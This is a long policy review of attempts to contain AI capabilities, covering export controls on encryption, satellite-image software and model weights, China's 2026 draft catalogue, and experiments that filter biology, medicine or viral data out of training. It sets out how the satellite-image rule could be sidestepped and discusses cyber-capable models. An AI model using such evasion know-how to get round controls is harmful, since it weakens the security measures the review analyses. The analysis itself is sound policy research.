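A secrecy order is much stricter than any current restriction on an AI subfield. It stops the inventor from publishing, selling or discussing the invention, so outsiders have nothing to read. American export controls do not cover published research. An export control on AI software therefore probably could not reduce follow-on invention by as much as the quarter to two-fifths that de Rassenfosse and colleagues measured for secrecy orders. The closest parallel is a method that its developer never publishes. Even then, a secrecy order binds the inventor by law, whereas nothing prevents a rival laboratory from discovering the same method and posting it online.

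Secrecy of less than a year made no difference to patents, because the patent office would not have published them by then anyway. AI researchers often publish as soon as they finish a paper, so a delay of a few months can matter. But competitors in AI also move faster, and a three-year secret would be much harder to keep.

The secrecy and wartime studies count new discoveries, but an excluded party usually wants to reproduce a capability it knows somebody already has, which should be easier than discovering something new. American biochemists in 1917, by contrast, did not know which German results they were missing.

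The 2007 rule is politically closer to the AI case, but Liu and colleagues studied only physical goods, which are less like AI. The final rule also covered 14 types of software and technology, which would have been a better guide to AI, but the study leaves them out. The incentive to find a substitute should be at least as strong for software. A substitute may also arrive sooner, because a team can copy a published method without first building a factory, but no study here has measured that.

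Neighbouring fields slowed down along with the restricted one, which counts against the idea that neighbours will always make up for what a restriction removes. It also means that a restriction can hold back harmless work in fields nobody meant to restrict. In de Rassenfosse and colleagues' data, that work was American. Whether AI's subfields would behave the same way depends on how much of their shared knowledge is already public. The secret inventions had no open version for neighbouring fields to use, while most AI methods do.

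## Export controls written for one kind of software or one part of AI

Governments have tried for decades to control software whose methods are public. Their first large attempt targeted encryption, long before anyone wrote an export rule for AI.

### Encryption and hacking tools

Until the end of 1996 the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could usually export consumer products only with short keys, typically of 40 bits, so Netscape made one version of its web browser with strong encryption for Americans and another with weak encryption for everyone else. The algorithms were public. In 1994 the State Department freely allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of several strong ciphers, but not of a floppy disk containing the same code, even though anyone abroad could buy the book and type the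 code in.

In January 2000 the government dropped most export limits on consumer encryption products. By then foreign companies were selling strong encryption. The controls had probably slowed its spread among ordinary users, who used whatever came with their browser, but they did little to stop anyone willing to copy code out of a book. They also left a weakness that put Americans at risk too. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could make many websites use the old export-grade encryption, which had become easy to break.

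The second precedent did more harm to defenders. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control systems for creating, operating or delivering "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how programs run. They were targeting companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. But the controls also covered the technology for developing intrusion software, and people who defend computers need much the same knowledge as people who attack them. A researcher who finds a flaw often proves it by writing a program that exploits it, and sending that program to a foreign software maker appeared to count as an export.

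When BIS proposed an American version in May 2015, it received more than 200 comments, most of them critical, and did not go ahead. That year Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a Tokyo contest that awards prizes for finding flaws in phones, because it thought Japan's version of the rule was too difficult to comply with. In December 2017, four years after adopting the rule, the Wassenaar members corrected it by exempting technology that people share to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. The American version did not come into force until 2022.

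### The satellite-image rule

In November 2018, BIS asked for comments on 14 broad categories of emerging technology. One was AI and machine learning, which BIS divided into subfields such as computer vision, speech processing, natural language processing and reinforcement learning. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020), the breadth of the categories added to speculation that sweeping controls would follow. In January 2020, BIS instead published a rule on a single kind of satellite-image software. The law firm called it the first export control explicitly for a kind of AI software with both civilian and military uses.

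BIS did not explain which security problem made the rule urgent. Akin Gump's lawyers suspected that BIS chose the temporary list because the usual process for emerging technologies would have required it to publish a proposal first.

Suppose an analyst wants to find one type of lorry in thousands of satellite photographs. As the Bureau of Industry and Security defined the software, which it listed as 0D521, the rule applied only to a product that did all of the following:

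- It gave the analyst a graphical interface for marking lorries, and things that were not lorries, in the photographs.
- It reduced the differences between the marked lorries by standardising their scale, colour and rotation.
- It trained a deep convolutional neural network on these examples to detect lorries.
- It used the trained network to find lorries in other photographs, by matching their rotational pattern with that of the examples.

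Rotation gets so much attention because lorries point in every direction in overhead images, whereas they are nearly always the right way up in images taken from the street.

A product that lacked any one of these features fell outside the rule, and a competent programmer could do without each of them.

| Feature left out | A product outside the rule | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical interface | A program that reads photographs somebody has already marked with a separate tool | Some convenience |
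| Standardised examples | A program that trains on many rotated and resized copies of each example | Some computing time |
| Convolutional network | A program that trains a transformer instead | Possibly nothing |
| Matching by rotation | A program that trains the network but leaves the search to other software | Some time joining the two together |

The case in the third row soon became realistic. In October 2020, nine months after the rule took effect, Google researchers published an image-recognition transformer that made little use of convolution. BIS had tied its rule to convolutional networks, which researchers were about to start replacing.

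The four features constrained sellers much more than people trying to rebuild the software. An American company that split a product in two to avoid needing a licence would have risked breaking the law, because the regulations forbid deliberate evasion, while a foreign team could have written its own program from published methods without that risk.

The rule was also vague enough to cover more than BIS may have intended. The law firm Akin Gump pointed out that the regulations don't define "geospatial". Some readers might limit the word to images from satellites and surveillance aircraft, while others might include data from the laser scanners on cars or a phone video tagged with its location. It was unclear what matching a "rotational pattern" meant. The firm suggested that if it meant recognising the same object from different angles, companies might want to tell BIS whether most image-recognition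 software already did that. A cautious exporter could therefore have applied for licences it didn't need, while engineers abroad continued their work.

Even for software that met the definition, the rule did not cover the technology needed to develop, produce or use it, or products that benefited from it. An American engineer could explain to a foreign customer how such a program worked without breaking this particular rule. But showing the source code to a colleague on a work visa required a licence unless the colleague was Canadian, even if the colleague had written it. This is an odd result for a control on a military advantage, since a colleague who wrote the code already knows how it works.

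Public data was available too. In 2018 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit helped release xView, a public collection of satellite images with about a million labelled objects. The same year, researchers at Wuhan University and elsewhere published DOTA, a collection of aerial images in which the box around each object is rotated to match its direction. Chinese researchers were therefore working on the rotation problem in public two years before BIS restricted American software for solving it. The rule did not cover any data, even the labelled pictures of rare weapons that would be hardest to replace.

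### How the satellite-image rule ended

BIS meant its control on satellite-image analysis to become international. The American government sent its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year, but the members did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, so BIS extended the control in January 2021. The members held only limited discussions that year, which left too little time for the proposal, and BIS extended the control again in January 2022. Seven weeks later Russia, a member of the Arrangement, invaded Ukraine. The Arrangement decides by consensus, so the invasion probably hurt the proposal's chances.

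After three years, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could continue the control only if a senior official decided that this served national security or foreign policy, and it had to publish the decision. In the BIS table of temporary listings, the software was due to revert to EAR99, the lowest level of control, on 6 January 2023 unless BIS reclassified or reissued it. A copy of the table from November 2025 shows no later date. The software's presence in the table doesn't mean that the control is still in force, because the table also lists an epoxy for hiding electronic components from X-rays that was due to revert in 2016. The satellite-image control appears to have lapsed after three years, though it may have moved to another entry on the main list.

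The 2022 extension notice explains the delay at Wassenaar but gives no evidence that the rule had slowed anybody down. It doesn't report how many licences companies requested, how many BIS refused, or whether foreign products had improved in the meantime. The rule's clear start date would make it a good case to evaluate. Until someone does so, the rule's early end shows only that the United States had not secured international agreement in the time allowed, which can happen whether or not a control is working.

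### The machine shop and its tools

A month after the rule appeared, Flynn (2020) set out which parts of AI he thought the United States could usefully control. He wrote the report, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He mainly distinguishes general-purpose software, such as the free libraries programmers use to build neural networks, from software for one application. He compares the first to a machinist's shop and the second to the specialised tools made there.

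Flynn argues that export controls on AI software libraries would fail. Most of the software is already free online, and many of the algorithms it uses are decades old. Companies that sell expensive software have a reason to fight piracy, but the companies behind these libraries want as many people as possible to use them, because outside developers improve them for free and new employees already know the tools. Controls would also cut American researchers off from a community that works mostly online.

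He is much more favourable to controls on finished tools. Producing a good one takes effort and money, and the seller profits by limiting who gets it. His example is Palantir, an American data-analysis company that charges many thousands of dollars per user. Such controls do less economic damage, and he expects many AI researchers to support them if they keep surveillance tools from repressive governments. He thinks enforcement would still be difficult, and that existing rules already cover most of what is needed.

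Flynn therefore supports narrow controls in principle. But his comparison also implies a limit on what they can achieve, because a rule on one tool does not restrict the means of making a substitute. Making one still takes time, skill and labelled data, which might be enough to stop a small police force but would probably only inconvenience a state with its own satellites and engineers.

The argument depends on data being easy to get. Flynn himself stresses that a general-purpose algorithm can do nothing useful until someone trains it on specific data, and notes that American munitions rules already cover some militarily sensitive datasets.

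Flynn preferred to control the equipment for making advanced chips, which only a few firms in democratic countries could supply. He warned against restricting chips first. When export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer, China used its own, and the machine was the fastest in the world for two years. The substitution gave China's chip industry income and experience. This is one case, and a supercomputer built for prestige can absorb costs that a commercial product can't, but economic theory would predict that restricting chips encourages a country to make its own.

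### China's 2020 listing of recommendation algorithms

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. In August 2020 it added several kinds of AI to the list of those that need a licence, including technology that uses people's data to recommend content to them. Two weeks earlier President Trump had ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of TikTok, whose recommendation algorithm was a large part of its value. ByteDance would now need Beijing's permission to include the algorithm in a sale.

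Nobody could have expected the listing to deny Americans the ability to recommend short videos. It applied to transferring the technology abroad, and Americans could still use the app. It also didn't cover published research on recommendation, a subfield in which American companies were already strong. Google researchers had described YouTube's system in a 2016 paper, and Instagram launched Reels, its imitation of TikTok, in the same month as the listing.

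The listing did protect one company's system, including its unpublished engineering and what it had learned from hundreds of millions of users. No sale followed, but the listing was not the only obstacle, since American courts also blocked Trump's ban on the app and the next administration revoked it. When the two governments returned to the question in 2025, Chinese officials spoke of licensing the algorithm. The listing seems to have worked as leverage over a deal, but it provides almost no evidence about containing a capability, because the other side already had the capability.

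### China's October 2026 draft

The next revision, which China's commerce and science ministries proposed on 16 October 2026, would go much further, adding 40 items to the catalogue. Of the 23 that concern AI, six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the AI items, which range from whole models to quite narrow applications. The proposed bans include:

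- tools that use AI to write malicious code and evade detection, if they meet certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems;
- high-performance AI agents for use in similarly sensitive settings;
- models that companies offer as a service after training them on what Chinese law calls "core data", its most sensitive category.

The items that would need a licence include AI that finds software vulnerabilities, systems that detect faked media with at least 98 per cent accuracy, voice identification, translation of Chinese and minority languages, certain chip designs, and software for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI processors. They also include the core technology of the largest or best models.

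ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, explains that officials would count a model if it met any one of three conditions. The first is using at least 10²⁶ calculations in training. No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 was thought to have reached this threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of it. The second is having at least two trillion parameters, which four Chinese models had reached. The third is ranking in the world's top ten for overall performance, a specialised ability, number of uses, safety, training efficiency or other measures.

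The parameter limit is easy to avoid, because developers choose how large to make a model and could stop just short of two trillion. But they can't know in advance whether a model will meet the top-ten test, since that depends on what competitors release. The draft also does not name a ranking body, and rankings disagree. A fairly weak model could qualify because many people use it, or because it does one specialised task well.

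For such models, the control would cover the trained parameters, intermediate versions, source code, architecture, and methods for efficient training and use. If it covered only the parameters, a foreign company could buy the training methods and produce a similar model itself.

The draft would leave two large areas unrestricted. It exempts AI technology already in the public domain, for example through an academic paper or an open-source release. According to the commerce ministry, foreigners could also keep using restricted models through apps and online services. They would need a licence only if the developer installed the model on infrastructure abroad.

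The second exclusion makes sense if Beijing wants to protect Chinese intellectual property, because an online customer never receives the model. It makes less sense as a way to contain a dangerous capability, since a foreigner can get help from a restricted model without owning it. However, the developer can at least watch for misuse and close an account.

The public-domain exemption resembles the American one, but it is especially important in China because the leading developers there have often released open-weight models. A company could avoid the control by publishing a model before the rule takes effect, and ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to publish quickly. It is less clear what would happen to models published afterwards. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that a ministry spokesperson said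 licences for open-source AI would clear immediately on filing. An analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute replied that nobody yet knew what this would mean in practice. If clearance is automatic, the most widely copied Chinese models will still leave the country, but the ministry will have a record of them.

The data conditions have a different gap. "Important data" is a less sensitive category than core data, and a model trained on it would need a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that a model could escape this condition if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training material and did not substantially improve research ability in the field concerned, and if the model did not reproduce that data. Checking these claims would presumably depend on the developer's own records, and a small amount of the right data can matter a great deal.

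The cybersecurity items raise the same problem that Wassenaar's members met in 2013. The draft would ban tools for certain kinds of attack but require licences for tools that find vulnerabilities. One model may do both, since someone has to find a flaw before they can exploit it or fix it. Officials would have to decide which use a product was for, and foreign defenders might wait for a licence while attackers used something already public.

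### What followed the draft

The consultation closed on 15 November 2026. Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the additions as a draft two days later, as did Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) on 3 December. The bans and licence requirements had therefore apparently not taken effect by then.

The announcement's registration requirement applied from the first day, 16 October. Exporters must now register before they sell or license any of the 40 technologies abroad, or transfer control of them to a foreign owner. The duty covers exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions and thinks Beijing wants better information before it decides what to license. The registration form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source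 releases.

The rule on transfers of control follows a deal that Chinese authorities had reversed. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Under the new catalogue, a similar purchase would need an export licence even if the start-up had moved its headquarters abroad. The rule addresses the movement of people and know-how, which a list of software products would not cover.

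Some developers changed their products within weeks. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot AI did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the parameters, so outsiders could not download and modify the full version.

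The draft may have influenced these companies before it became law. The timing fits, but they had other reasons for caution. American developers had been limiting access to their most capable cyber models for months, and CrowdStrike, a security company, had just reported that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, carried out security reviews before it released a model in August, two months before the draft. Alibaba may also have wanted to earn more from its best model. If the draft did contribute, it changed what companies were willing to publish, which the American satellite-image rule did not attempt to do.

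### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The United States took a blunter approach on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. According to the National Law Review, the order came in an unpublished letter that required an export licence before any foreign person could use the models. The department reportedly relied on its general export powers and its rules about military intelligence.

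A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions.

This restriction covered two products, whatever subject they were used for. A foreign hospital that wanted to summarise medical records lost access, as did any foreign intelligence service. Officials can't license a general model's ability to translate while withholding its knowledge of software flaws, because both are part of the same model. Only the developer can restrict particular topics, either by training the model to refuse some requests or by blocking them. Fable 5's return with more safeguards was a step towards restriction by topic.

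Foreign customers could still use older American models and whatever other companies offered. In mid-June the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with a licence that permits almost any use. American government evaluators later judged it comparable to an American model about six months older. A customer who switched therefore lost some quality but kept most of what the newest models could do. By mid-2026 Chinese models handled roughly 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many different models. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of the market, but many people evidently knew how to switch models.

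The order provides little evidence about whether outsiders can rebuild a capability, since nobody trains a leading model in three weeks. The Chinese models that appeared that summer were in development long before the letter. The order did show that substitutes for ordinary work were already on sale. The same may not be true for the most dangerous cyber abilities, because an overall comparison between two models doesn't show how they compare on one rare skill.

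The suspension may also have made substitutes more attractive. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could turn off access overnight, both American AI companies and the economies that depended on them would suffer. A customer who has lost access once will pay more for a source that nobody can cut off, such as an open-weight model on the customer's own machines. There are no figures yet on how many customers left because of the order.

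The order is harder to assess because the Commerce Department never published the letters, so outsiders don't know which ability worried it or what would have counted as success. For satellite-image software, the department explained in general terms why it required a license and defined the product in detail. It published neither a reason nor a definition for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### The November 2026 chip rule and its exemption for recommender systems

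Under American controls on AI chips, Chinese companies could still use the chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that selling such a service was not an export, since the customer received no hardware, software or technology. On 15 November, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to close this gap. The rule took effect four days later.

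Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low. BIS sets it at 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the leading developers train their models on many thousands of chips.

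The rule controls a general input, but it also treats one subfield differently, leaving it open while BIS restricts nearly everything else. A data centre may exceed the limit without a licence if it provides the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system" and the exporter reports the arrangement.

According to WilmerHale, a system qualifies for the exemption only if all it does is organise or recommend what a business offers, as the suggestions on shopping sites do. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) expects some social media and online shopping companies to benefit, but says the details are still unsettled.

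The exemption spares a large and apparently harmless business, but it is hard to police because the same chips can both rank videos and train a language model. To catch a violation, BIS would need to know what was running on machines in another country. Vaynman and Volpe describe the same problem in arms control. BIS has made the data centres partly responsible for showing compliance. If one will not or cannot supply enough information to verify it, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a violation.

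Knowledge could leak through the exemption even if everyone followed its terms. Some newer recommender systems use transformers to predict which item a person will choose next, much as a language model predicts the next word. A company that trains these systems on thousands of advanced chips learns how to divide the work between processors and recover when some fail, and both skills carry over to language models. This probably matters little for the largest Chinese companies, which already have plenty of such experience, but it could matter more for a newcomer.

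China restricted the export of recommendation algorithms in 2020, and the United States has now judged the same subfield safe enough to exempt. Each government acted on its own interests, and the difference between them is a reason not to treat any list of sensitive subfields as a neutral ranking of danger.

### The control on model weights that nobody enforced

The November rule also ended an earlier attempt to control models directly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, best known for its worldwide system of chip licences. It also added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights, or trained parameters, of advanced closed models. According to the National Law Review, companies needed a licence to send these weights anywhere in the world, and BIS would normally refuse one for countries outside a short list of allies. The rule also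 covered models trained abroad if the facility used American AI chips.

The new administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, so a later official could in theory have started enforcing it without writing a new rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of the earlier rule and removed the entry for model weights.

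The old US rule and China's draft both use a threshold of 10²⁶ training calculations. The United States deleted its control on weights a month after China proposed a similar one. The US government never put its control into practice, so it provides no evidence about leakage. Because it covered closed models, it would have done nothing about open-weight models of similar ability, and its effect would have shrunk as open models improved.

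The United States can still restrict individual models. The June order did not depend on 4E091, and the Commerce Department could presumably send another letter. But developers no longer have a published rule that defines the boundary.

### Military uses that narrow rules miss

Controls of this kind start from a judgment about which dangers matter. Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that debate over AI and national security has focused on too few dangers, above all help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, armed forces are using AI for intelligence, surveillance and selecting targets. Commercial models can contribute to this work although nobody designed them for it, and the personal information in their training data may help identify people.

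The satellite-image rule shows that regulators had paid some attention to targeting, but it applied to software "specially designed" to train a network on images of the ground from above. A commercial model that can answer questions about any photograph was not specially designed for that, even if an army later trains it on pictures of tanks. China's proposed ban on agents for defence systems depends on the setting in which they are used, so a general agent that a foreign army buys and then adapts could be just as hard to restrict.

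One response is to base export controls on the user instead of the software, as the United States did with its 2007 rule on goods for the Chinese military. Flynn favours this too. Such controls would cover targeting software of any design, provided that the seller knew who the customer was. They would not stop an army from downloading an open-weight model, or apply to the armed forces of countries that the exporting government considers friendly, whose use of AI also worries Khlaaf and her co-authors.

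They suggest that governments may need to keep military AI separate from commercial models, and to keep personal data out of those models. Excluding the data would reduce what an army could get from a commercial product. A state with its own surveillance records could still train a published design on them, so the measure would most restrict armed forces that have to rely on what companies sell. The data would also have to be excluded before training, because export licensing cannot remove it from a model that people have already downloaded.

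## Experiments that remove one domain of knowledge from an AI model

An AI developer can train the same model twice, once on all its data and once with a single topic removed, with everything else the same. Comparing the two models shows how removing the topic affects performance on it, and whether there are side effects on neighbouring topics. This is the nearest thing to a controlled test of a subfield restriction, because nobody can rerun history without an export control to see what difference it made.

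Such an experiment directly tests only data filtering. A model learns from whatever text its developers leave in. Even if it can't make up for missing data, a laboratory that loses a source might, because it can hire people, run experiments or look for another source.

### Removing biology related to weapons

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied whether filtering could make an open-weight model safer to release. As a stand-in for the dangerous material, they used published biology that relates to biological weapons but is fairly harmless in itself.

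The researchers used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 papers on the stand-in topic. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final stage. Their weaker filter worked the same way in the main stage. In the final stage, it passed the documents that contained at least two terms to a classifier, a program that judged each text as a whole and kept some of them, so the filter removed only 5 per cent of that stage's documents.

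O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so the filtered models had as much training as the unfiltered one.

Measuring what the models had learned was difficult because always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the standard four-option multiple-choice test. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also made a second test in which the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare them. Guessing would score about 25 per cent on either test.

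| Model | Removed biology, multiple choice | Removed biology, answers rated separately | General exam (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Stronger filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

On the second test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, so the removal seems to have worked almost completely. On the multiple-choice test, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the filtered models scored 9 or 10 points above chance, so they kept at least half of the measured ability.

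The multiple-choice test may partly measure skill at taking such tests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this explanation for a similar discrepancy elsewhere in their study. They also found that training models on deliberately false documents about the topic often raised the scores, so the scores can't be measuring only knowledge.

General ability hardly changed, whereas the American secrecy orders slowed neighbouring fields almost as much as the restricted ones. This difference probably arises because inventors need earlier inventions to make new ones, while a model learns ordinary biology from existing textbooks and articles.

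O'Brien and colleagues next trained the models further on text about the removed topic, as someone with a downloaded copy could. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models whose knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after training. Further training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly undid the suppression in those other models but did not bring the knowledge back in the filtered ones. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 305 million tokens, less than 0.1 per cent of the models' original training text, is not much in absolute terms.

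Filtering did not help when the prompt contained the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well if they could read the abstract, because they could still understand and use facts they lacked. A filtered model with a search engine might be nearly as useful to an attacker as an unfiltered one for information that is easy to find online. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the attacker could then also search without the model. That is true of a single fact, but it is less reassuring if the hard part is combining many facts.

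### Deciding what to remove

Anthropic reported a weaker effect in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The model's score on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing would score 25, so it kept two-thirds of its score above chance. Its scores on tests of general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

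The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so it had little knowledge for filtering to remove. The result is therefore weak evidence about models capable enough to be dangerous.

Chen and colleagues removed more text when they set a stricter threshold, but this harmed ordinary chemistry and biology before other subjects. Their classifiers also behaved unpredictably. The one that did best on specially written test documents was too expensive to run on everything, so they used it to recheck what a cheaper classifier had flagged. With both classifiers, the model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than with no filtering. They suspect this happened because real web pages differed too much from the test documents.

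O'Brien and colleagues had a similar problem. Their list of terms caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents in a sample, but 56 per cent of the documents it flagged, and would have removed, were harmless. That share is probably much higher in ordinary web text, where relevant documents are rarer than in the sample.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to depend less on accurate labels. The developer trains the model so that knowledge of the dangerous topic collects in a chosen set of parameters, then deletes those parameters. If dangerous documents are mislabelled as harmless, part of what the model learns from them still collects there and is deleted too. The developer could also keep the complete model for trusted users and release the reduced one to everyone else.

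Companies already filter the training data for some of the models they release. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI says in the documentation for its open-weight model that it removed harmful content from the training data, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. But O'Brien and colleagues complain that none of the leading developers has explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the results. The public evidence therefore comes from much smaller models.

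### Whether filtering works better on larger models

The experiments published in 2026 mostly suggest that larger models work out less of the missing knowledge than smaller ones do, at least up to a few billion parameters.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove knowledge of medicine from models while keeping knowledge of biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, removing whole documents from the training data for some and only the tokens about medicine for others.

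When Rathi and Radford removed tokens, the largest filtered models predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They were slightly worse at biology, with no noticeable effect on subjects less related to medicine.

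Whole-document filtering may be less effective because a model can learn from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on English pages but learned basic French because some of those pages quoted a little French. A filter that judged each page as a whole would have kept those pages.

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. Both improved, but the unfiltered models improved faster because they had medical text to learn from. So a filtered model's absolute ability can rise even while filtering becomes more effective as measured by the gap. A government worried about a particular level of danger would care more about the absolute ability.

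Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples left in its training data, or from a handful that it finds with a search tool. Their models had under two billion parameters, while several Chinese models already have two trillion, and the trend may not continue over a thousandfold increase in size.

### Leaving viruses out of biological models

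Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a model trained on millions of these chains can help predict how changing one will affect the protein. Developers left out data on viruses when training two of these models, for safety reasons.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes two biological models trained without some viral data. The training data for Evo 2, which learns from genomes, leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The training data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, leaves out a large set of viral proteins. ESM3's developers found that this made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly any worse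 on other proteins. The effect on Evo 2 is less certain because no version trained with the missing viruses exists for comparison.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models of an older design, ESM-2, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They then checked how well the models' predictions about mutations agreed with laboratory measurements.

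From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between prediction and measurement for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models and by 0.071 in the filtered ones, about 36 per cent as much. For other proteins, it rose by 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it.

This is close to a direct measurement of leakage. The filter was meant to stop the models from getting better at viral proteins, but about a third of the improvement happened anyway because the models could learn something about viruses from the remaining data. That estimate is uncertain, with a range of 13 to 60 per cent. Most of the lost improvement came from a single family of viruses, so the average is a poor guide to the others.

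In the two largest models, filtering did less damage to predictions of whether a viral protein would remain stable than to predictions of fitness. That makes sense if stability depends more than fitness does on chemistry that all proteins share. Maiwald and colleagues also question how durable such exclusions are.

### Whether a dangerous skill comes with general ability

Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others. Developers usually train newer models with more computing power and more data of every kind, which would raise all their scores together even if each skill depended entirely on its own data. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that a dangerous skill is inseparable from general ability.

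Filtering a domain out of the training data can reduce a model's knowledge of that domain with little effect on its general ability. O'Brien and colleagues' weaker filter reduced one measure of the removed biology nearly to chance and left the score on the general exam almost unchanged. To find out whether a skill follows from general ability, researchers have to withhold the data for that skill and see whether the skill appears anyway.

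The most worrying example so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations because it could find and exploit software flaws. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and the ability came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

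The research organisation Epoch AI checked Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview's ability against about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. It concluded that the model was a major advance in exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. An attacker must first find the flaw, which is a separate skill.

Better coding could improve both defense and attack, because defenders and attackers need much the same knowledge of software. If this explains Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software, a developer that wanted to remove that skill would have to make the model worse at finding bugs, which is a large part of what customers pay for. Citations between subfields would not reveal this connection.

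However, a model with no training on security tasks may still have read a great deal about security, because public code and websites contain many descriptions of flaws and how programmers fixed them. Anthropic's account shows that a developer can produce a dangerous cyber skill without aiming for it, but not that the skill would have appeared if all security material had also been removed from the training data. There is no version of Mythos Preview trained without that material to compare it with.

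### Facts and skills

These results suggest that factual knowledge is easier to remove than a skill built from general reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues propose a similar contrast, but between knowledge and tendencies such as using toxic language. Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, so a filter can catch most of them. A model doesn't need precise knowledge to use toxic language, and other researchers have found that filtering out toxic text doesn't reliably make models safer.

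Chess provides a cleaner test of facts against skills. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small models to predict moves in recorded games. A player whose king is under attack, or in check, must end the attack on the next move. Some of the models were given complete games but were not trained to predict the reply to a check.

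One of these models largely failed to learn that a player in check must get out of it, but it was almost as good as a fully trained model at predicting which legal move a player would choose. It gave nearly half its probability to moves that were illegal only because the king was in check, compared with 2 per cent for the fully trained model. When Marosi and Antal looked only at the legal replies, the move it rated most likely was the one actually played in 64 per cent of positions, compared with 68 per cent for the fully trained model and 30 per cent by chance.

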